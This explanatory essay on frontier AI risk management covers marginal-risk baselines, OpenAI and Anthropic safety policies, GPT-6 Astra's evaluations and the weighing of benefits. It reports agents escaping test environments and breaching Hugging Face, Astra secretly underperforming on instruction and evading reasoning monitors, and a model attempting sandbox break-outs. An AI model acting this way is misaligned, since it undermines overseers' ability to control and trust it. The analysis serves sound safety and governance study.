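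These sums assume that every addition lasts. Developers retire old models and defenders improve, so the real total could rise more slowly or fall. That is less likely with open models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a closed model but cannot effectively recall weights that people have downloaded. It argues that comparing each open release with the one before would be a "slippery slope", and that using existing models as the baseline could make the overall risk grow exponentially.

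A moving baseline can also relax the rules for a model that has not become any safer. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard checks for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. This would direct effort towards the newest dangers, but if the best closed models improved, an open model that needed standard checks this year might need only light ones next year, even though it could still do the same things. Lighter checks would make sense if defences had caught up, but a comparison between models cannot establish that. According to the framework itself, a comparison at release does not settle how much harm may follow.

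### When every developer points to the others

If three companies sell similar models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, because criminals could use the other two. Each model's marginal risk may be close to zero while the total risk from all three is high.

Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every operator liable. The analogy is a good argument against the view that a marginal risk of zero settles who is responsible, though it doesn't show that one operator could have saved the worker by acting alone.

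Companies might also compare their models with ones that their rivals have not released yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so.

The claim that weaker safeguards would add no risk may also be wrong. According to Williams and colleagues, the risk of deliberate misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the rival's dangerous model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. For example, a criminal who already has an account with a famous chatbot may never have heard of an obscure open model, or may lack the hardware to run it.

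The claim is even weaker for accidents. If a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use models like it, whether or not a competitor's model is just as bad. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, almost double the chance for a single model.

A company would also need to know how capable the rival's model is and how well its safeguards work. Developers find this hard to assess even for their own models, and competitors keep some of their safeguards secret. The company also has an incentive to judge its rival careless if doing so would save it money.

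### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allow

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical capability system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own required safeguards for that kind of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support its claim that they are.

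Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". The policy's conditions make it stricter than this suggests. The rival must already have released its model, so OpenAI cannot justify a release by predicting that one will. But the least careful developer still determines how much risk the others may take, and OpenAI does not define a meaningful increase in risk. Twenty successive increases of 0.05 points might each be too small to qualify, even though they add up to a full point.

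Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it does not use the clause, because its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not make clear whether this influence could count as an adjustment that OpenAI has to announce.

OpenAI's 2026 governance framework for regulators reads more like an absolute standard. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk enough. But it gives no probability for what is acceptable, and its threshold for helping novices make biological weapons still uses the tools of 2021 as a baseline. European rules leave some room for comparisons with rivals. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU code appears to let companies compare their security against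 theft with that of open models, but is less clear about other safeguards.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. The October 2024 version allowed this if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

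The 2026 rewrite gave the comparison a much larger role. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to commit to strict future safeguards, which it would relax if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now makes weaker commitments, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic argues that a careful developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe. This is a claim about necessity, and people can dispute it even if they accept how marginal risk is calculated.

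For each threat it assesses, Anthropic now has to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on an argument about marginal risk to justify continuing, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

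The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve these risk reports and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. When marginal analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

This check is useful because it makes people outside the management team take responsibility for the argument. But Anthropic doesn't define what counts as a major role, and it sets no level of absolute risk at which the marginal argument stops being acceptable. The board and the trust could approve twenty small additions to the risk as easily as one. The rule also doesn't give them independent information about competitors, although the trust can request an outside review. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent rule, although a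 committee of its board oversees safety decisions.

Williams and Freund worried that the earlier policy, with its promise to pause and its exception for when rivals were careless, would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Requiring board approval doesn't remove that temptation, but the company has to convince more people. The duty to publish the absolute risk probably does more to counter it, since outsiders can object to a high total even if they can't check the company's claim about added risk. Still, Williams and Freund doubt that a report of unacceptable risk would alarm the public as much as a pause would.

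Anthropic gives up the marginal-risk argument in one case. If it has, or is about to have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This is consistent, because the argument depends on a rival having a comparable model. With several companies close in capability, though, such evidence will be rare, and the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

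### What each baseline is good for

A fixed date in the past is the best baseline for tracking how far AI as a whole has changed the danger. It makes results from different years comparable and shows how increases in risk add up. It is a poor basis for choosing between two current models, because eventually every strong model will far exceed the tools of 2021. Trials will also become harder to run as search engines and laboratory software come with AI built in. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company that is alone in keeping to a fixed standard could fall behind less careful competitors, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI.

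Today's rival models are a better baseline for an urgent decision about one product, such as whether to withdraw a model after someone bypasses its filters. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in the dispute over Fable 5. This comparison can show whether a restriction would deny attackers anything they couldn't get from those rivals, but it cannot show that the existing level of danger is acceptable.

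A company's own previous model is a convenient baseline for deciding whether a new version needs a full set of tests. However, this baseline changes the most often, so each modest upgrade in a series could look unremarkable. Human performance is a suitable baseline for decisions about replacing people, such as when a hospital wants to know whether an AI system would miss more tumours than its radiologists do.

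None of these comparisons can determine how much total risk people should accept. In the invented example, a company could publish all three figures (1.50%, 0.50 points and 0.05 points) and try to observe one limit for each release and another for the total. It could meet the limit for each release by itself, but not the limit for the total, because most of the risk comes from other companies. In aviation, a regulator makes this decision instead of individual firms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

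## Whether a model has crossed a threshold: the limits of the evidence

Once a company has chosen a threshold and a baseline, it still has to find out whether its model has crossed the threshold. It cannot test this directly for biological weapons, because only building a weapon would be conclusive. Testers therefore measure something easier and safer, and infer from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold.

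### From a sentence to a score

OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns novices who use a model to create known threats. To apply it to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI first had to guess what holds novices back. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI settled on laboratory skill, especially the know-how people gain by doing experiments and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. It then chose four sets of questions about these skills and set a reference score for each, based on how well human experts had done.

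| What the questions cover | Mark to beat | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra had beaten three of the four marks and, as a precaution, treated it as High. One of the three results depends on how testers count refusals. The set on hard-to-find know-how has 60 questions, and Astra's score is equivalent to 38 correct answers, ten short of the mark. But Astra refused or only partly answered another 16 questions, and OpenAI counted those as correct. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%,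 which also beats the mark.

Counting refusals as successes makes sense if the main worry is missing a danger, but it also means that training a model to refuse can make it look more dangerous. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its adjusted scores to safety training.

The questions are also only a proxy for the ability that matters. Someone who can explain why an experiment failed may still be unable to grow a virus. The proxies are more remote for the Critical level, which includes helping experts design new threats. One asks the model to predict how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect its function, and another to predict how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells that carry proteins from various mammals. OpenAI says it is difficult to set pass marks for such tasks, and it relied partly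 on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four of the current Critical tests. This is some evidence that it could not design a new pathogen, but an expert might need its help with something the tests don't cover.

### Errors in both directions

To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tries to imitate a capable attacker. It tests a version that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, and treats the result as a minimum because someone may later find a better way to use the model. A test can also miss a capability by ending too soon. When OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a well-defended browser without human guidance, it took 29 hours to break into a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

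Thorough testing can itself be dangerous, and developers need some idea of the result before they can choose precautions. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, while the company had deliberately lowered their safeguards. In one of these escapes, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

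Other errors make a model look stronger than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that Astra had learned about some of those flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and succeeded with that. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

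A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can underperform secretly, but doesn't show that it tends to underperform without being told to.

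Tests of propensity can also mislead because a model may behave better when it detects a test. OpenAI lists this among the limitations of its evidence that Astra follows security rules.

### The zone of ambiguity

Even a fairly good test can leave the main question open. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of new models are dangerous in some particular way. A test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 40% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 270 of the 300 dangerous ones and 280 of the 700 safe ones, so the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is:

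270 / (270 + 280) ≈ 49%

The test leaves 450 models unflagged, of which 30 are dangerous, or about 7%. In this example the absence of a flag is quite reassuring, but a flagged model is only slightly more likely than not to be dangerous.

As models improve, the test flags more of them. Suppose models have learned so much biology that it flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones. A flag then raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 30% to 32%.

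In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

Running more tests of the same kind may not help much. In the original example, a second flag from an independent test of equal quality would raise the chance from 49% to 68%. But two quizzes about laboratory work are not independent, because a model trained on a lot of biology text will probably do well on both.

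Ambiguous evidence also makes it harder for people to agree. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It now says this mostly did not happen, although there was some effect. One possible reason follows from Bayes' rule, the formula behind the calculation above. Someone who starts by thinking that 10% of such models are dangerous should raise the figure to 20% after a flag, and someone who starts at 60% should raise it to 77%. Both have interpreted the same result correctly, but their estimates still differ widely. Anthropic also blames a political climate that favoured competitiveness and economic growth, so clearer evidence might not have been enough.

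### Laboratory trials

The most direct way to reduce the ambiguity is to run an uplift trial in a laboratory. Such a trial resembles the threat more closely than a quiz does, because it includes the clumsiness and confusion of real beginners.

Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial but describes the results as ambiguous, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. OpenAI has also used laboratory studies and says further ones could change its decision to treat Astra as High.

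Small numbers are another likely source of ambiguity in such trials. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 75 novices attempt hard tasks with a model and 75 without. Eight people in the first group finish and four in the second. This doubling of the success rate would be alarming if it were a real effect. But if the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly a third of such trials. Recruiting several hundred more people would help but would probably also delay the result.

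A trial result can still be useful after a stronger model has come out, but it is better for confirming a danger than for ruling one out. If the old model helped novices a great deal, its successor probably would too, unless better safeguards prevented it. If the old model made no difference, the result is much weaker evidence about the new one.

### Two statistical proposals

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how often testing misses a crossed threshold. They place all dangers on one scale and call the model's true level yₜ and the threshold y*. Testers estimate the true level from the most dangerous thing they have seen the model do. The function r(u) stands for how sensitive the tests are at level u. The chance of detecting that the model has crossed the threshold is then:

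P(detection) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to yₜ

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 per unit everywhere. Testers then have a 39% chance of detecting the crossing when a model is one unit past the threshold, 63% at two units and 86% at four. They will often discover a crossing late, and in this example their estimate of the model's level will eventually be about two units too low on average. If they have no tests for the levels just above the threshold, r(u) is zero there, and they cannot detect the crossing until the model has passed those levels.

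Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing money between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. They warn that competition between developers can keep people from building up good testing or acting on its results. Their model is simple and puts dangers on one scale, which real dangers don't fit. It also has no false alarms, because a test for a level the system has not reached always comes out negative. This makes it more useful for thinking about missed dangers than about the ambiguity in biology, where safe AI systems may also test positive.

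In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, object that many thresholds depend only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios. To handle mixed evidence, they propose estimating the risk itself with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. When new evidence changes one probability, the rest change with it.

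Their case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. A much smaller network than theirs, with invented numbers, shows the idea. Suppose the chance of a sharp rise in losses is 60% if a model can write convincing personal messages and email filters fall behind, 20% if it can write them and the filters keep up, and 5% if it cannot write them. Before testing, analysts think there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability and a 70% chance that the filters will keep up. The overall risk is:

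0.5 × (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%) + 0.5 × 5% = 18.5%

A test then raises the estimated chance that the model has the ability to 90%, and the estimated risk rises to about 29%. Analysts later learn that the filters are doing badly and put the chance that they will keep up at 40%, lower than before. The estimated risk rises to about 40%, although the model has not changed. A company with a risk threshold of 35% would now have to act, but it would see no reason to if it looked only at the test.

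This method requires people to write down their assumptions, so critics can dispute a particular number instead of the whole conclusion. But many of the numbers will come from expert judgement, especially for attacks that have never happened, and the result can look more precise than it is. The Berkeley researchers acknowledge that the networks have important limitations. They do not propose a definitive threshold, so someone would still have to justify choosing 35% as the point at which to act.

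### Astra and the Critical threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to make a decision before the evidence was complete. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had rated no previous model above High in this area.

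OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt at this level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. But when OpenAI received Astra's results, it was still using the 2025 definition, and it had to work out the safeguards while the model was in development.

OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and let other work continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this slowdown as required by the framework.

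OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives more detail about the requirements. Model-written code had to run in a more strongly isolated environment, and OpenAI was adding barriers so that one breach alone would not open a route to the internet. Automated monitors had to check every use of Astra with tools. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

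By then OpenAI had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. The threshold was therefore only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's most capable broadly deployed model. Only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities at first, followed by defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

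The evidence that Astra was Critical was strong, but it did not exactly match the wording of the threshold. A model can reach that level by producing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems. The system card describes such attacks on one browser and one operating system. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's results may not conflict with the system card's, since the set-ups differed and "hardened" can mean different things. Still, OpenAI could have used Irregular's finding to argue that Astra was only High, and it deserves some credit for choosing the more cautious interpretation.

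It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own halt rule. It did specify safeguards, and it paused work that did not meet them. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on the safeguards before the company's leaders approved the release. But OpenAI was setting the requirements, building the model and judging whether the requirements were sufficient, all within a few weeks. The rule lets development resume once OpenAI has specified a standard, so its strictness depends on the standard OpenAI chooses.

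OpenAI promised on 18 August to revise the framework, but it is unclear whether it has finished. It released Astra under the 2025 definition of Critical. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a general account of its safeguards from training to release. The status of the team that does this work is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the *Financial Times* reported its disbandment in July, but that OpenAI says the team still exists.

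The evidence for the safeguards also has limits. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has further filters to catch some of the rest. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in which they could try to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

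That is a large improvement, but OpenAI later added a warning that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Even in the same setting, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 100 independent tests without a failure. Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it writes down less of its reasoning and can control what it writes. Monitors with access to its actions as well as its reasoning did much better in most of OpenAI's sabotage tests, though Astra sometimes evaded those too.

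### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the decision can depend on who bears the burden of proof. An ambiguous result means more safeguards or a delay if the developer has to show that its model is safe, but the developer can go ahead if a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous.

The best argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they control most of the evidence. They have the versions of a model that do not refuse requests, the records of its training and the most time to test it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of how the model behaved as an agent. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe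 enough to operate. Bova and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed them for AI.

The main objection to demanding proof that a model lacks a capability is that nobody can provide it. A strict demand could therefore keep harmless models off the market, including models that would help people repair software. Developers can partly answer this objection by showing that their safeguards would work even if the model had the capability, but they then need good evidence about the safeguards.

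The burden should probably depend on what each mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of taking a precaution with a safe model, and L the loss from failing to take it with a dangerous one. If the precaution would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of danger, p, satisfies:

p > C / (C + L)

If the loss is ten times the cost, the precaution is worthwhile when the probability is above about 9%. In the invented example, that includes a flagged model, at 49%, but not an unflagged one, at 7%. If the loss is twenty times the cost, the minimum probability falls to about 5%, and the precaution is worthwhile even for the unflagged model. If the cost and the loss are equal, the minimum is 50%, which is slightly too high for the precaution to be worthwhile even for the flagged model.

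The same evidence can therefore justify a filter on one company's model but not a halt for the whole industry. Anthropic, for example, introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025 without being sure they were necessary, and found that it could do so at a reasonable cost. But its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking every other company to act.

The formula is less helpful for the worst outcomes. If L is enormous, almost any probability justifies almost any precaution, and a developer could never meet the burden. Supporters and opponents of strict rules will then argue about whether a probability of 0.1% or 0.001% is realistic, and none of OpenAI's tests on Astra can distinguish between the two. Song and colleagues argue that better risk measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. Placing the burden on developers would give them a reason to fund that research, since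 they would have to maintain the margins until it succeeded.

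## What makes a capability desirable

The rule for weighing a precaution is to compare what is lost by taking it with the loss it might prevent. Much of what is lost is the good the capability would have done, so a company or government can apply the rule only if it has some idea of the capability's value. People who call a capability desirable may mean that users or buyers want it, that it is good for society on balance, or that it is good for the people who bear the risk.

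### Wanted, good on balance, and good for those at risk

Scientists want AI that helps with research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. Nearly half used AI every day. On average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI, found that 98% of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Because OpenAI ran the study and the respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, this forecast is better evidence that scientists want such AI than that it will speed up discovery.

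The time AI saves a scientist may benefit society less than it benefits the scientist. About 44% of the 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test four. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory can still test only four, so it will discover more only if AI also helps it choose better ideas or test them faster.

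Checking AI output can use up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of surveyed scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Hall adds that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

AI tools that help individual scientists may even be bad for science as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI. They found that individual scientists gain influence while science concentrates on a narrower range of topics. Codreanu and colleagues similarly report a shift towards safer questions. Counting satisfied users would miss both effects, though neither makes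 research tools undesirable overall.

The people who bear the risk of a capability may neither use nor buy it. A virologist may want a model that solves problems in growing viruses, and society may gain a vaccine from it. If someone else uses the same model to start an outbreak, the victims will include people who have never used AI and were never consulted. In a survey Anthropic published, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

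Even without a disaster, a capability can have a large total benefit while most people get little of it. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 9% of workers accounted for more than half of the hours that workers said AI saved them. The savings rose steeply with education and income.

### What companies say about benefits

Company policies are much more specific about harm than about benefit. For example, OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability all concern the risk it creates. Anthropic's policy is unusual in requiring a "risk-benefit determination", in which the company explains whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

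The first report under this rule was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. About 74 of its pages cover four kinds of catastrophic risk, and about four cover benefits. Anthropic argues that staying at the frontier lets it do good it could not do otherwise, by putting extra effort into especially beneficial uses, developing safety practices cheap enough for other companies to copy, and informing governments and the public about what AI can do.

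Anthropic's examples include discounts of 70–75% for non-profits and its published methods for training and examining models. It also says that more than 10,000 scientists had used its scientific literature search tools in the previous 28 days. It concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because that work keeps the company in a position to carry out potentially beneficial activities.

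The argument may be right, but it can't be used to rank capabilities. If the main benefit of a capability is keeping Anthropic competitive, then writing advertisements is as valuable as designing vaccines whenever both help the company compete equally well. The examples also describe what Anthropic did or how many people used its products, without estimating how much better off anyone became. Anthropic admits that by staying at the frontier it may speed up other developers, and that it isn't obvious whether faster AI development is good or bad overall. That uncertainty could easily be larger than the benefits Anthropic lists.

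Anthropic said in February that it might have to rely more on the benefits section if risks rose. By August it had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because its models had entered outside systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company still considered the cost-benefit test passed but said this could change as its systems became more capable.

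The August report also disclosed a stronger internal model, "Model 2", which Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders cannot use a model that stays inside the company, so it could benefit them only indirectly, for instance through safety research.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, describes the updated case for benefits. It includes the delayed release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's support for some safety laws and its openness about its own failures. thezvi sees some merit in these claims but objects that the company "cannot be objective" about whether its own work is worthwhile. The same commentary shows how much further Anthropic goes in quantifying harm. For catastrophes from novel weapons, the company discusses estimates ranging from 1 in 20,000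 to 1 in 50 per decade. Such figures are very uncertain, but readers can dispute them, as thezvi does. The February report offers no comparable estimate of benefit.

Outside reviewers also have more information about risks than about benefits. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's conclusion about automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's policy asks external reviewers to judge whether a report contains enough information to assess the risks, and to recommend ways of reducing them. They may dispute any key claim, which could include one about benefits, but the policy doesn't ask them to check the benefits separately.

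This imbalance has a reasonable defence. Customers pay for AI because they expect to benefit, so a company already has a measure of demand and a strong reason to increase it. Sales don't measure the risk to strangers who might die in a pandemic, so a safety policy has to account for it. This defence holds for what buyers want, but sales figures don't measure whether the range of scientific research has narrowed or whether an AI tutor's students have learned anything.

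### Why evidence of benefit comes later

Developers can test for many dangers before release, but whether a capability does good depends heavily on what people do with it afterwards. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, had very different results.

In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, though the strongest students gained the most.

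*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used the Khan Academy website during daily remedial maths sessions, with an AI tutor that coached them instead of giving answers. They seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

At a large American university, an AI tutor seems to have done harm. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a median student down to about the 36th percentile. The estimate across all courses was smaller and statistically weaker. Students with access also participated much less in the course's online activities,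 and the estimated losses were greater for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

The trials differed in the students' ages, the subject, the software and the teacher's role, so their results don't contradict one another. But they make it hard to call "the ability to tutor" good or bad. Before release, a developer can test whether a model explains fractions correctly more easily than whether students will ignore the tutor, as many did in Tennessee, or use it in place of coursework, one possible reading of the university results.

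Whether a capability seems desirable also depends on what people measure. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research relevant to schools and found that students did better on maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI tools, but that results were mixed when researchers tested them without the tools. A student who wants a finished essay and a parent who wants a child to learn to write could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

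Only 20 of the more than 800 papers in that review gave strong evidence of cause and effect, and none of those 20 studied students in American schools. Stanford SCALE's update, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), had 52 such papers by November, five of them on students in American schools. School districts had to decide sooner. New York and Los Angeles moved to restrict generative AI in classrooms, while Miami-Dade gave Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026).

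Developers have good reasons to test for danger before they test for benefit. They can't responsibly release a model to find out whether it causes a pandemic. Testers can also do a fairly good job of imitating a determined person who wants dangerous help from a model, whereas the benefits depend on the habits of millions of ordinary users. But testing in this order means that on the day of release, decision-makers may have dozens of scores for danger and only hopes or sales forecasts for benefit, and they can easily give too much weight to whichever they find more convincing.

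Companies could test the benefits of a capability, such as tutoring, with the same basic trial design used to test uplift for biological weapons. A developer that already limits access to a capability could give it to a random selection of qualified applicants and compare their results with those of the other applicants. This might deny help to someone who needs it for urgent security work, but the delay would often be tolerable for research tools or tutors. The trial would miss slow effects, such as a change in which questions scientists study.

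### Weighing benefits against a fixed limit

Even with perfect evidence, people would still have to decide how to combine benefits and risks. They could use a cost-benefit rule and approve any capability whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms, or they could set a fixed limit on risk and reject any capability that exceeds it, however large the benefits.

A cost-benefit rule and a limit on the chance of a large loss can give different answers. In an invented example, releasing a model brings a benefit of 100 and a 0.5% chance of a loss of 10,000. The expected loss is 0.005 × 10,000 = 50, so the net benefit is 50 and the release passes the cost-benefit rule. It fails a rule that limits the chance of such a loss to 0.1%. The table adds two more invented options.

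| Option | Benefit | Chance of losing 10,000 | Expected loss | Balance | Cost-benefit rule | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release as it is | 100 | 0.5% | 50 | +50 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Release with a strict filter | 60 | 0.1% | 10 | +50 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Release a minor feature | 5 | 0.1% | 10 | −5 | Forbidden | Allowed |

The filter reduces both the benefit and the expected loss by 40 units, so the cost-benefit rule rates releasing the model with and without it equally. The minor feature's risk is within the limit, but the feature is not worth having. A company could apply the limit first and then choose the best remaining option, which here would be the release with the filter.

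Supporters of the cost-benefit rule can argue that a limit can also harm people. If the 100 units were lives that a new medicine would save, forbidding the release would result in 50 more deaths on average, and deaths from inaction are as bad as deaths from action.

The case for a limit is strongest when the probability is uncertain. With a benefit of 100, the balance turns negative once the chance of the loss exceeds 1%. Current tests cannot distinguish between such small probabilities, so analysts could estimate 0.5% when the true chance is 1.2%, which makes the balance minus 20. If they estimate 0.1% and the true chance is ten times higher, the release still breaks even. A limit also doesn't require anyone to estimate the benefit, which is useful when the evidence won't arrive for two years.

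Another reason for a limit is that the people who benefit from a release may not be the ones who bear the loss. In principle, those who gain 100 could pay 50 into an insurance fund and still be better off. An insurer that covered 200 similar, unrelated releases would collect 10,000 and expect to pay for about one loss of that size. But several AI models could share a weakness and cause losses together, and no payment can compensate people who are killed. Without working insurance, a release may be good on balance and still bad for those at risk. In Anthropic's survey, 47% of Americans chose legal liability for harm as one of the best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, but a company that has earned 100 cannot pay damages of 10,000.

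### Options that one scale may not rank

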